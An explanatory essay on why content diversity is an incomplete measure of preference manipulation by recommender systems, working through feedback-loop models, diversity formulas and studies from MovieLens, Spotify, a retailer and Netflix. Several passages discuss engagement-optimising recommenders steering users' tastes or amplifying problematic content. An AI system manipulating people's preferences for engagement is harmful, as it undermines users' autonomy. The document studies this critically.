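# Content diversity as an incomplete measure of preference manipulation by recommender systems

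## Recommenders, preferences and the claim about diversity

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as films, books, posts or videos, for each user. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use it to show each person a few items from a very large stock. Amazon introduced a simple method for recommending similar products in 1998, according to *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), a study of the company's book recommendations. Amazon's later systems also use browsing and buying records.

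What people see can change what they like, and recommenders control much of what people see. Researchers therefore ask whether these systems alter their users' tastes, and many try to answer by measuring content diversity, which is how varied a set of items is, by category or by the distance between item features. If a user's films grow more alike year after year, something may be narrowing that user's taste. Content diversity is easy to compute and relevant to the question, but it leaves out much of the evidence needed to call a recommender manipulative, because of how the recommender and the user affect each other.

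### The loop between user and recommender

Ray Jiang and colleagues published a model of this exchange in 2019, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) restate for a single user in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. At each discrete step t, the system shows the user a list, or slate, of items from its catalogue (αₜ in their notation). The user has some degree of interest in each item, μₜ, and responds with feedback, cₜ, which is clicks in the simplest version and ratings or purchases in others. The system then uses the slate and the feedback to update its model from Θₜ to Θₜ₊₁, and the updated model produces the next slate.

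Up to this point the process only finds out what someone likes. But the user's interest at the next step, μₜ₊₁, may depend on the slate and on the user's own response to it, as well as on the earlier interest. In compact form:

Θₜ₊₁ = f(Θₜ, αₜ, cₜ)

μₜ₊₁ = g(μₜ, αₜ, cₜ)

The system's operator knows f, because it is a training procedure, but nobody knows how a particular person changes, which is what g describes.

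Suppose a viewer opens a video site one evening and finds a sourdough tutorial, some football highlights, a comedy clip and a news report. She watches the tutorial. The software records the view and raises its estimate that she will watch baking videos, so it recommends two the next evening. By then she has baked a loaf, enjoyed it, and developed a new interest in baking. A month later, baking videos make up half of each evening's recommendations, and she watches most of them. The log of recommendations and clicks might look much the same if she had already been interested in baking when she first came to the site and the software had only discovered that interest.

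The loop can also involve objectionable content. In an example from *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a video recommender converges on showing a user mostly such videos, and the user may end up seeking and liking them.

Rakova and Chowdhury draw the loop in two ways, using terms from the study of how human operators supervise automated machinery. The user is the supervisor in one drawing, where the recommender adjusts to her choices, and the recommender is the supervisor in the other, where it issues slates and receives feedback while her interests adjust. They conclude that both drawings represent the original model adequately. A researcher therefore can't tell from the structure of the loop whether the user is directing the recommender or the recommender is directing her, and needs evidence about her interests themselves.

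### Behaviour, preference, shift and manipulation

That evidence is hard to get, and arguments about recommenders often confuse four things. Behaviour is what a user does, such as watching, reading, buying or rating, and the log records it. A preference is what she likes or values, which no log contains. Services treat much of a user's behaviour as a statement of preference. Rakova and Chowdhury, following the anthropologist Nick Seaver, mention that companies treat videos stopped partway, recommendations skipped and songs played again as ratings.

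Behaviour is a poor stand-in for preferences. Users can choose only from the slate, so they may click on an item they don't much like because the others are worse. They are also inconsistent. Rakova and Chowdhury cite several studies in which users rated the same item differently at different times. Much of what people do is also missing from the data that researchers can obtain. Rystrøm's Amazon data, for instance, contain nothing about customers who bought a book and never rated it.

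So researchers infer preferences, which requires an assumption about how people choose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) state theirs explicitly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ, an item as a vector x, and the item's value to the user as the dot product uₜ · x. They then assume a choice model, a rule that gives the probability P(x | s, u) that a user with preferences u picks item x from slate s. Using this rule, they can infer which preferences would make the user's choices likely.

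The slate matters as much as the click in this calculation. Watching the sourdough tutorial is strong evidence of a taste for baking if the slate also held three videos that the viewer would have enjoyed, and weak evidence if everything else on it bored her. But outsiders often don't have access to the slates. Rakova and Chowdhury used ratings from MovieLens, a non-commercial film site maintained by the University of Minnesota, but had to leave its recommendation lists out of their experiments because they are not public. A preference inferred from behaviour in any such way is called a revealed preference, though the inference is less certain than the name suggests.

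A preference shift is any change in what a user likes over time, whether it comes from age, friends, the season, boredom or a recommender. The part caused by the recommender is the induced shift. To isolate it, a researcher needs some idea of how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues assume in their 2022 paper that every recommender has some influence on preferences. If they are right, the size and direction of an induced shift matter more than its existence. They add that standard engagement measures don't detect these shifts. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well if the user kept clicking.

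Manipulation is narrower still. It is influence that is objectionable because of how or why someone or something exerts it. There is no consensus definition, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that existing accounts define it by varying combinations of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They also point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender helps a reader stay informed.

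The baking viewer may be delighted with her new hobby. The recommender at least partly induced her shift, but few people would call that manipulation. The judgement is harder if the operator had trained the system to maximise her viewing over months, and training had favoured slates that turn people into bakers because bakers watch more. Carroll and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms in the 2022 paper. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them, so a system that optimises long-term engagement can gain by moving users towards the easier ones. The viewer's behaviour, preferences and shift could be identical in both cases.

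### From the filter bubble to a measure of variety

Public worry about such influence centered on the filter bubble, a phrase the activist Eli Pariser introduced in 2011. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book *The Filter Bubble*, describes the filters of large websites as "prediction engines" that form and refine a theory of who each person is and what that person will want next. Together, Pariser argues, these filters surround each user with a separate universe of information. He considers the bubble new in three ways. Each user is alone in it, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. It is invisible, since Google does not tell people who it thinks they are. Finally, users do not choose to enter it the way they choose to watch a partisan news channel.

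None of these features concerns variety. Invisibility and the absence of choice are closer to what Carroll, Chan and colleagues call covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. *The Filter Bubble* also described narrowing, and Gillispie's review mentions its "ever-narrowing You Loop". Narrowing was the feature that became a research programme.

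Nguyen (2014) makes this step in an account for the website of GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens. Nguyen takes Pariser's argument to be that recommenders may trap users in increasingly similar content, and turns it into two questions that can be answered from ratings: whether the recommended films grow narrower as users keep rating, and whether the films users watch do too, perhaps because of the recommendations. In the abstract of the resulting paper, *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and colleagues describe it as the first, to their knowledge, to measure the filter bubble as content diversity for individual users.

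There were good reasons for this choice. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It*, call narrow content one of the classic criticisms of recommenders. Films carry tags and genres, so a researcher can calculate the variety of a list without questioning users. The MovieLens data are free and well documented, which is partly why, by Rystrøm's account, most empirical work on preference manipulation has used them. Studying whether users understand the filter, or would have agreed to it, requires interviews or access to the platform.

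Bengani and colleagues stress that "diversity" has many meanings and note that commercial recommenders typically include algorithms that diversify the slate. An operator can therefore set the variety of what people see independently of how their tastes are changing.

"Filter bubble" has no fixed meaning either. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found the terminology fragmented. They define individual diversity as the variety of a user's behaviour, of the items consumed and of the accounts followed, and a filter bubble as the conformity of items to the user's own preferences or beliefs. By that definition, a person with wide tastes could be in a filter bubble containing very different items. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* uses the term for narrowing exposure and reserves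 "echo chamber" for the progressive reinforcement of a user's own views. Given such different definitions, it is unsurprising that critics fault the term for a lack of empirical specificity and for inconsistent findings, as *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) records.

Pariser no longer treats variety as the central issue. In a 2021 interview for The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble*, he called his original idea a "content-centric way of thinking" and said he had come to put more weight on relationships. He once thought that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservative views, but he now thinks such a person often sees the most inflammatory item and comes away with a lower opinion of the channel and its audience. This is his impression, and he offers no data for it. If he is right, though, more varied content can leave attitudes unchanged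 or harden them while still improving a diversity score.

### Where the claim comes from

Rystrøm calls content diversity "an important but incomplete measure of preference manipulation". He studied whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder for users to change their preferences between 1998 and 2018, and found a rising trend in one score but, as he concedes, no "smoking gun". His remark about diversity comes in his review of earlier work, at the end of a paragraph on the MovieLens study. It is a single sentence beginning with "Also", right after he complains that the study left out a middle group of users. He gives no reason or example for the remark, and the next paragraph turns to a different measure.

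It is not clear what "incomplete" means there. A few lines earlier, Rystrøm describes exposure to less diverse content as a type of preference manipulation. On that view, a diversity measure detects one kind of manipulation and misses the others. But Nguyen concluded from the same MovieLens data, in which users who ignored the recommendations narrowed their consumption more than those who took them, that "narrowing consumption is just the natural state of developing preferences". If that is even partly true, a fall in diversity need not be manipulation, and the measure raises false alarms as well as missing cases.

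Rystrøm leaves out an argument that follows from the feedback loop. Researchers compute content diversity from either the slates, αₜ, or what users did with them, cₜ, but a charge of manipulation concerns the user's interests, μₜ. To infer manipulation from a change in diversity, a researcher has to show that it reflects a change in the user's interests, that the recommender caused that change in interests, and that the change came about in an objectionable way. A diversity score does not establish any of these. Showing the cause requires a comparison with what would have happened under another recommender or none, and showing that the process was objectionable requires facts about incentives, concealment or the user's own wishes.

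Rakova and Chowdhury make a related complaint about evaluation in general. They write that existing metrics assess either the algorithm's output or the human's behaviour, and that the field needs metrics for the interaction between them. Diversity of exposure is a measure of output, and diversity of consumption is a measure of behaviour.

The word "important" is also defensible. The slate is the part of the loop that the operator controls, and a viewer is unlikely to develop a taste for something she is never shown. A shrinking range of slates can limit what she might come to like before her preferences have shifted at all, and researchers with access to the slates can detect this narrowing without a theory of how her mind works.

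Researchers have proposed several ways to study the user's side of the loop. Barrier-to-Exit measures how much a user must do before their ratings show that a taste has faded. Escape potential measures how far recommendations change when users change their behaviour. Researchers have also proposed estimating preference shift against a baseline and running experiments in which they ask people directly about their tastes and attitudes.

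## How content diversity is measured and what the studies found

To calculate content diversity, a researcher has to choose a set of items and a formula. Both choices affect the result and account for part of the disagreement among published studies.

### Scores for one person's items

Suppose the baking viewer's video site has eight categories. In the first week it recommends 20 videos, five each from baking, football, comedy and news. She watches three baking videos, three football, two comedy and two news. In the fifth week it recommends ten baking videos, four football, four comedy and two news. She watches eight of the baking videos, one football video and one comedy video.

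The simplest score is the number of categories covered, or the share of available categories covered. The recommendations cover four of the eight categories (50%) in both weeks, while her viewing drops from four categories to three. The score counts a category the same whether it supplies one video or ten, so it doesn't reflect the increase in baking videos among the recommendations.

The share of the top category does increase with that growth. Baking goes from 25% to 50% of the recommendations, and the top category's share of her viewing goes from 30% to 80%. But this score doesn't reflect the mix of videos outside the top category. If the other ten recommendations in the fifth week had all been football videos, the score for the recommendations would still be 50%.

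Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory, uses all the shares. If sᵢ is the share of items in category i, then

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

Entropy is 0 when every item belongs to the same category. With k categories, it reaches its maximum, ln k, when all have equal shares. The first week's recommendations are split equally among four categories, so H = ln 4 = 1.39. In the fifth week the shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and H falls to 1.22.

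| | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, week 5 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Top category's share | 25% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.64 |

The entropy of her exposure fell by 12% and that of her consumption by 53%. A researcher would report mild narrowing from the slates alone but a collapse from the viewing log alone.

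Entropy also depends on how much a person consumes. Someone who watches a single baking video scores 0, and someone who watches two videos with one category each can't score above 0.69, however broad their tastes.

All three scores depend on how fine the categories are. Suppose another viewer watches two videos on each of five sports and two on each of five kinds of cooking. A month later he watches ten football videos and ten baking videos. If the site files everything under "sport" or "food", his entropy is 0.69 in both months. If each sport and each kind of cooking has its own category, his entropy falls by 70%, from 2.30 to 0.69. Finer categories often make narrowing look stronger, but not always. If he had instead given up sport and watched two videos on each of ten kinds of cooking, his entropy would have fallen to zero with the broad categories and stayed at 2.30 with the fine ones.

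Researchers can avoid categories by describing each item with numerical features and averaging the distance between every pair of items. For n items with distance d(i, j) between items i and j,

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

where the sum runs over each pair once. Imagine three comedies, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how well the tags "scary" and "romantic" fit it: (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). The straight-line distances between them are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.67. If a film at (0.3, 0) replaces the last one, the distances become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average drops to 0.40. A score based on genre would miss this, because all the films are comedies.

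### The MovieLens study

The 2014 MovieLens study compared films using the tag genome, a dataset by Vig, Sen and Riedl that describes the content of each film through tags. The team chose it because the traditional method compares films by user ratings, which, Nguyen points out, do not show how similar the films are in content.

The team excluded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens suggests those films to collect data on a new user's tastes. It also excluded ratings from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before they joined. This gap also let users get familiar with the site while MovieLens collected more data on their tastes. The team divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and calculated, for each user, the percentage of blocks in which the user had followed recommendations.

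The team plotted these percentages from highest to lowest and saw natural cut-offs at 50% and 0%. It put users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks in the following group, and users who never took any in the ignoring group. It then compared each group's average diversity at the beginning and end of the rating histories, and compared the two groups with each other at both points.

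The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, although Nguyen and Hui call the narrowing slight. Consumption narrowed less among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them, and the users who followed them also rated films more positively, but neither result fits the filter bubble argument.

The comparison's main weakness is that users sorted themselves into the groups. People who accept recommendations may be more curious to begin with, and they might have kept a wider range of films on any site. The group that ignored recommendations also used MovieLens, so the comparison does not show what happens to people without a recommender.

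Rakova and Chowdhury object, as Rystrøm does, that the study left out users who took recommendations in some blocks but fewer than half. Comparing only the two extremes can't show how narrowing changes as people rely more on recommendations. The omitted users could have narrowed more than either group.

Ratings are also a poor record of repeat consumption. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) excludes rating data because a rating is a one-off evaluation, whereas people repeatedly buy the same coffee and play the same artist. MovieLens ratings can show that someone's newly rated films resemble each other more, but they reveal little about someone who has stopped exploring and rewatches old favourites.

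*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, 2020) uses a simulation to explain the MovieLens result. The simulated users consume increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations weaken this tendency, but they also make users more like one another. Narrowing might be natural, as Nguyen suggested. A reader who enjoys a crime novel, for example, learns something about other crime novels but nothing about poetry, so another crime novel is the safer choice next time.

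Evidence from music streaming is less favourable to recommenders. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2020 study of Spotify listening by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people chose more varied music for themselves than the algorithms chose for them. Listeners whose habits grew more diverse did so by moving away from algorithmic listening. On MovieLens, by contrast, people who avoided recommendations narrowed more than those who followed them. Neither the Spotify nor the MovieLens researchers randomly assigned people to follow or avoid recommendations, so differences between the people could explain both results.

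### Variety within users and across them

The scores so far describe one person's items. Aggregate diversity describes all users' items together, and it can move in the opposite direction from the individual scores. In an example from Holtz and colleagues, four users each consume one item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person's entropy, counted over items, rises from 0 to 0.69, while the entropy of the pooled consumption falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

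*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) describes how recommenders can introduce each person to new products but often introduce everyone to the same ones. This helps explain why shoppers report discovering products through recommendations even when overall sales are becoming more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that basic design choices affect how concentrated sales become, so a manager can choose a recommender that concentrates them less.

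Economists usually measure aggregate diversity by how unequally consumption is spread over items. If sᵢ is now item i's share of all consumption and there are N items, two common scores are

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

G = (1 / 2N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

HHI is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index and G is the Gini coefficient. Higher values of both mean less diversity, but the two don't always agree. Suppose four films share 120 viewings. If they receive 72, 36, 12 and 0, HHI is 0.46 and G is 0.50. If they receive 90, 10, 10 and 10, HHI rises to 0.58 and G is still 0.50. HHI squares each film's share, so the most-watched film gets most of the weight, while the Gini coefficient also reflects gaps among the smaller titles. HHI rises here even though viewers now watch all four films instead of three.

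Some researchers directly measure how much the items two users consume overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that both have consumed by the number that at least one has consumed. If one person has bought A, B and C and another has bought B, C and D, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, put variety within users and difference between them into one framework. They place every item on a single line according to its genre. For each user j, they calculate the average position of the items consumed, μⱼ, and the variance of those positions, σⱼ². Then

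intra-user diversity = average of σⱼ² over all users

inter-user diversity = variance of μⱼ across users

filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

Suppose one user watched items at positions 1 and 3, and another watched items at 7 and 9. Each user's positions have a variance of 1, so intra-user diversity is 1. Their averages are 2 and 8, so inter-user diversity is 9, and the filter bubble effect is also 9. If a recommender then leads both users to watch items at 4 and 6, inter-user diversity and the filter bubble effect fall to 0. Intra-user diversity is still 1, although both users now watch quite different items from before.

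Anwar and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation where each of 1,000 users picks one item per round for 100 rounds, while new items keep arriving. An item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's preferred genre. Users can judge both only roughly, and they rely on recommendations to judge better. Three of the recommenders tested use past consumption, for instance by showing how many people have chosen each item. Compared with no recommendations, these three greatly reduced the differences between users' choices but hardly changed the average variety within each user's choices.

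Popularity explains the result. Most simulated users prefer genres near the middle of the line, so items there are chosen most often, and their high counts then attract users with unusual tastes. Average variety within users stayed stable because mainstream users consumed a narrower range than before while niche users consumed a wider one. None of these changes came from a change in taste, since the users' preferences are fixed throughout.

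Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations made each simulated user's consumption more varied, while Anwar and colleagues found little effect. Both teams found that recommendations made users more alike. Anwar and colleagues also tested a different design, which compared an item's popularity only with that of other items in the same genre. Users still became more alike, but each user's consumption became much more varied.

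### Two field experiments with opposite results

A field experiment can avoid the self-selection in the MovieLens study by randomly assigning users to different recommendations. Two large ones, at a retailer and at Spotify, reached opposite conclusions.

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar studied a large North American retailer with more than 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. They tested collaborative filtering, which recommends what customers with similar histories have bought or viewed. Compared with no recommendations, it reduced aggregate sales diversity across a wide range of product categories, and the effect was larger for systems based on purchases than for those based on page views. Individual diversity did not fall and in some cases rose. A summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where Lee worked, describes people exploring and buying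 more products while the recommender sends them to the same ones, at the expense of niche products.

Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment that Spotify ran on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries between 18 April and 2 May 2019. None had streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before. All saw a row of ten suggested podcasts called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network selected the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic data. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age band and country.

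Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy over Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.51% lower in the treatment group. To measure differences between listeners, Holtz and colleagues used a formula they call intragroup diversity:

ID = (1/n) × Σ [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]²

Here Γⱼ lists the share of listener j's streams in each category, Γ̄ is the average of those lists, n is the number of listeners, and the cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. If one of two listeners plays only comedy and the other only news, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the average, and ID is about 0.09. If both split their streams equally between comedy and news, ID is 0. In the experiment, ID was 0.710 in the control group and 0.753 in the treatment group, a rise of 5.96%. The treatment group's listening was narrower for each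 person but more varied across people, the reverse of the pattern at the retailer.

Average individual diversity fell among users who streamed something, but across all users, including those who streamed nothing, average entropy was 21.16% higher in the treatment group. A person who streams nothing has an entropy of 0, and personalisation increased the number of people who streamed something by 36.33%. Among streamers, the ratio of average entropy in the treatment group to that in the control group was 0.8849. Multiplying this by 1.3633 gives 1.206, a 20.6% increase, which accounts for nearly all of the rise across all users.

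Leaving out non-streamers creates another problem, because the treatment affected who became a streamer. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the 11.51% is therefore not a causal effect. They also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group, using age, gender and account age to predict who those people were. For them, personalisation lowered entropy by 0.070. This estimate is causal if those three facts capture the relevant differences between people, which is a strong assumption.

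Part of the measured narrowing could also come from personalised lists containing podcasts with fewer category tags. When a podcast has several tags, the researchers divide its streams equally among them. *World's Best Parents* has four, so someone who plays only that show has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who plays a sports podcast and a true-crime podcast with one tag each has an entropy of 0.69. The people whom personalisation turned into podcast listeners streamed about 1.5 podcasts each on average, so one show's tags can strongly affect their entropy. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell from their analysis how much of the narrowing comes from tagging.

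They attribute the conflict with Lee and Hosanagar to differences in measures, algorithms and settings. The measure of aggregate diversity can't be the whole explanation, because personalisation still made consumption less concentrated when they used a Gini coefficient, as studies of sales usually do. For the 1,000 most popular podcasts, the coefficient was 0.642 in the treatment group and 0.692 in the control group.

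The comparison group is a more likely reason, at least for aggregate diversity. Lee and Hosanagar compared collaborative filtering with no recommendations. Spotify compared personalisation with lists of popular podcasts, which recommend the same ten shows to everyone in a demographic group. Nearly any personalised system would spread listening more widely than those lists.

Holtz and colleagues also looked for effects outside the home screen. Entropy was 17.70% lower in the treatment group for streams that began on the home screen, and 3.31% lower for streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search. The researchers suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own, and perhaps their preferences. But the differences shrank quickly after the experiment ended, which is evidence against a lasting change in taste. Spotify gave the personalised row to all users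 in late May, which confounds the follow-up comparison. In another version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues conclude that firms can "course correct" if recommendations have undesirable effects on consumption.

### Diversity as time passes

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated a longer feedback loop, of two years rather than two weeks, starting from real purchase records from Amazon customers and listening records from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, the data covered 1,021 Amazon users and 366 Last.fm users. They tested eight recommenders and retrained them each month on the simulated choices.

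The simulation's main control is the adoption rate, η, which is the probability that a simulated user selects an item from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise the user chooses from a personal set of candidates, of which 40% are generally popular items, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to the user. The team ran the simulation with η at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

When Barlacchi and colleagues compared outcomes at the end of the two years, higher adoption seemed to make individuals' consumption more diverse, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. Aggregate diversity on Amazon usually fell. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When the adoption rate under SpectralCF went from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets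 fell 86.4%. Under three of the recommenders, the average Jaccard index between Amazon users more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. On Last.fm, the index never rose by more than about 15%.

Fleder and Hosanagar described this pattern, in which individuals diversify while the market concentrates, and researchers call it the diversity paradox. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that it comes largely from comparing end points. When they held the adoption rate constant and followed users month by month, individual diversity declined under every recommender and in both datasets. At higher adoption rates, users started out more diverse, but their diversity still declined. A study that compares heavy and light users of recommendations at a single point in time could therefore find that heavy users are more diverse and miss that both groups are narrowing.

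The recommenders may not cause the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues report it for all adoption rates, and the rates they simulated start at 0, where users never take a recommendation. If users' choices narrow just as much at 0, the cause must be how the simulation models unaided choices, which draw heavily on past favourites. That would fit Aridor and colleagues' finding that people's choices also narrow without recommendations.

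Their individual diversity score measures how evenly a user spreads her consumption, not how wide its range is. They calculate it as a Gini coefficient over only the items the user has already consumed. A listener who has played ten artists once each scores 0, the most diverse result possible. If she then plays one of them ten more times, her score rises to 0.45 and she counts as less diverse, although she has still played the same ten artists. Someone who has played only two artists, equally often, also scores 0.

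Barlacchi and colleagues recognise this problem in one of their results. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm users' listening appeared to become more diverse as adoption rose, but niche artists gained hardly any new listeners. The researchers conclude that users were redistributing their attention among artists they already played.

### What Netflix's recommender is compared with

The most detailed recent evidence from a working service comes from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They estimated a model of viewing choices from about two million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025, when the catalogue had roughly 7,000 titles. The model represents a title's appeal to a viewer as the sum of three parts:

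appeal = match with the viewer's preferences + bonus for being recommended + random variation

The viewer's preferences depend on what that person has watched before. Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random in order to learn, and Zielnicki and colleagues use this variation to separate the bonus from the preferences. They checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of titles more often and others less. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

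They then used the model to estimate what people would watch if Netflix replaced its current recommender with one of three alternatives. The first picks titles at random, and the second shows everyone the most popular titles. The third is matrix factorisation, an older personalisation method that describes users and titles by a small number of hidden factors learned from past choices. The table gives the change from the current system for each alternative. Engagement is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

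| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Zielnicki and colleagues conclude that the current recommender keeps diversity relatively high while increasing engagement. The HHI figures support this, but the Gini coefficient barely changes. With a switch to popular titles, concentration rises sharply by HHI but falls very slightly by the Gini coefficient. The researchers explain that popularity lists would concentrate viewing on a small group of about equally dominant titles. Anyone using only the Gini coefficient would have concluded that personalisation made no difference to diversity.

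The result depends on the comparison, as it did at Spotify. By HHI, Netflix's recommender spreads viewing much more widely than a popularity list but slightly less widely than random selection. The matrix factorisation in the comparison is untuned, and the authors say it does not represent any particular system that Netflix used. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

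None of these figures measures individual diversity. If four viewers each watch only one film, and each watches a different one, the Gini coefficient and HHI are the same as if all four had watched all four films.

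## Changes in preference that diversity measures miss, and false alarms they raise

Scores for one person's items also leave something out, because they do not depend on which category has which share.

Suppose a man's viewing on a video site is 50% football, 30% comedy and 20% news. A year later it is 20% football, 30% comedy and 50% news. Football has gone from his most watched category to his least watched, but his diversity scores haven't changed. The entropy of his viewing is still 1.03 nats (1.485 bits), he still watches three categories, and his top category still has a 50% share.

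The total variation distance compares the two years category by category. For two sets of shares, p and q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It equals 0 when every category keeps its share and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. Here it is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the man's viewing has moved to a different category.

### Why the scores stay the same

Entropy is a sum with one term for each share, and each term depends only on the size of the share, not on its category. Rearranging the same shares among categories therefore leaves entropy unchanged. If a viewer split her time equally among four categories, then dropped them all and split it equally among four others, her entropy would be 1.39 both times, but the total variation distance between the two splits would be 1.

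Average pairwise distance misses a different kind of change. It depends only on the differences between items, so it stays the same if every item moves by the same amount in the same direction. The three comedies described earlier had "scary" and "romantic" scores of (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), with an average distance of 0.67. Much scarier films at (0.4, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6) and (1, 1) have the same average distance. A researcher could detect the move by comparing the average positions of the two sets, which are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6).

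Total variation distance is the same for a switch from football to rugby as for a switch from football to news. It also reflects chance variation. If someone likes baking and football equally and picks between them at random for ten videos a week, the distance from one week to the next will average about 0.18, even though their taste hasn't changed. Because it describes behaviour, it can't establish why the share of each topic changed.

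### Stronger tastes with the same mix

A person's tastes can also become stronger without any change in the mix of content. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models how this could happen. In the model, the recommender gives each item a score, s = u · x, where u is its estimate of the user's tastes and x describes the item. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 50% for a score of 0.

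The team assumes that users drift a little. They like items with positive scores slightly more often than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less often. The system learns from this feedback and moves its estimate in the same direction, and the users then drift relative to the new estimate. On average, each update has the form

uₜ₊₁ = (I + Σ cₓ x xᵀ) uₜ

where I is the identity matrix and every weight cₓ is positive. As long as the items vary in every dimension, the matrix in brackets lengthens any vector it multiplies. The vector u therefore grows at every step and never settles.

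Suppose a viewer's baking and football videos both have a score of 1, and the site shows her equal numbers of each. She likes 73% of them. If both scores rise to 3, she likes 95%. Half of the videos she likes are about baking in both cases, so her entropy stays at 0.69. The total variation distance between the two cases is 0, so this measure misses the change too. Dividing by the total to get shares removes any change that affects all categories equally.

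Tastes can also become more extreme within a category. The team simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items, 1% of which represented problematic content, and users whose initial tastes leaned towards that content. The chance that the system recommended a problematic item kept rising, even when the team cut such items to 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that appealed to the user at the start served as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. On a real site, a borderline clip and the more extreme clip that follows it may both be labelled "comedy", and a score based on categories would then miss the shift towards extreme content.

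The growth in the model follows from the assumption that users drift, so the proof doesn't show that real people drift. A diversity measure would have detected some of what happened in the simulations, because recommendations also narrowed to a small set of items that matched the user's initial tastes. But variety was a poor guide to how fast the preference vector grew. Recommenders that spread their choices more widely made it grow faster on artificial data but more slowly on data from MovieLens and a Yahoo song-rating survey.

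In a test on Facebook's video recommender, the team directly measured one type of content, borderline nudity. It found users for whom such videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw in a week, and multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for half of these users. The experiment ran for three weeks with about 37,000 users in each group. Treated users saw less of this content and interacted with content up to 2% more. The results cover only exposure and engagement, so they don't show whether anyone's taste for such videos had grown or faded.

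### Individual changes that cancel out

Changes in individuals can also cancel out across a population. If a recommender turned 100 baking fans into football fans and 100 football fans into baking fans, a survey would find the same number of each as before.

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show how this can happen in a mathematical model. Opinions and recommended items both have positions on a line. At each step,

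new opinion = a × initial opinion + b × current opinion + (1 − a − b) × position of the recommended item

The recommender can't observe opinions. It receives better feedback when an item is closer to the user's opinion, and it repeats the item with the best feedback so far, except when it tries a new one at random.

In the simplest case, the recommender picks one random item for each user at the start and repeats it forever. If users have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions (a = 0), each opinion moves all the way to the item. When the items come from the same bell-shaped distribution as the initial opinions, with variance σ², the final opinions also have that distribution, so the population looks unchanged. But each user has moved from one random point in the distribution to another, and the average squared shift is σ² + σ² = 2σ². If the standard deviation of opinions is 1, the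 root-mean-square shift is about 1.4.

Diversity measures would not detect the shift either. Each user sees a single item throughout, so individual diversity stays at zero. The pool of items across all users doesn't change, so aggregate diversity is constant.

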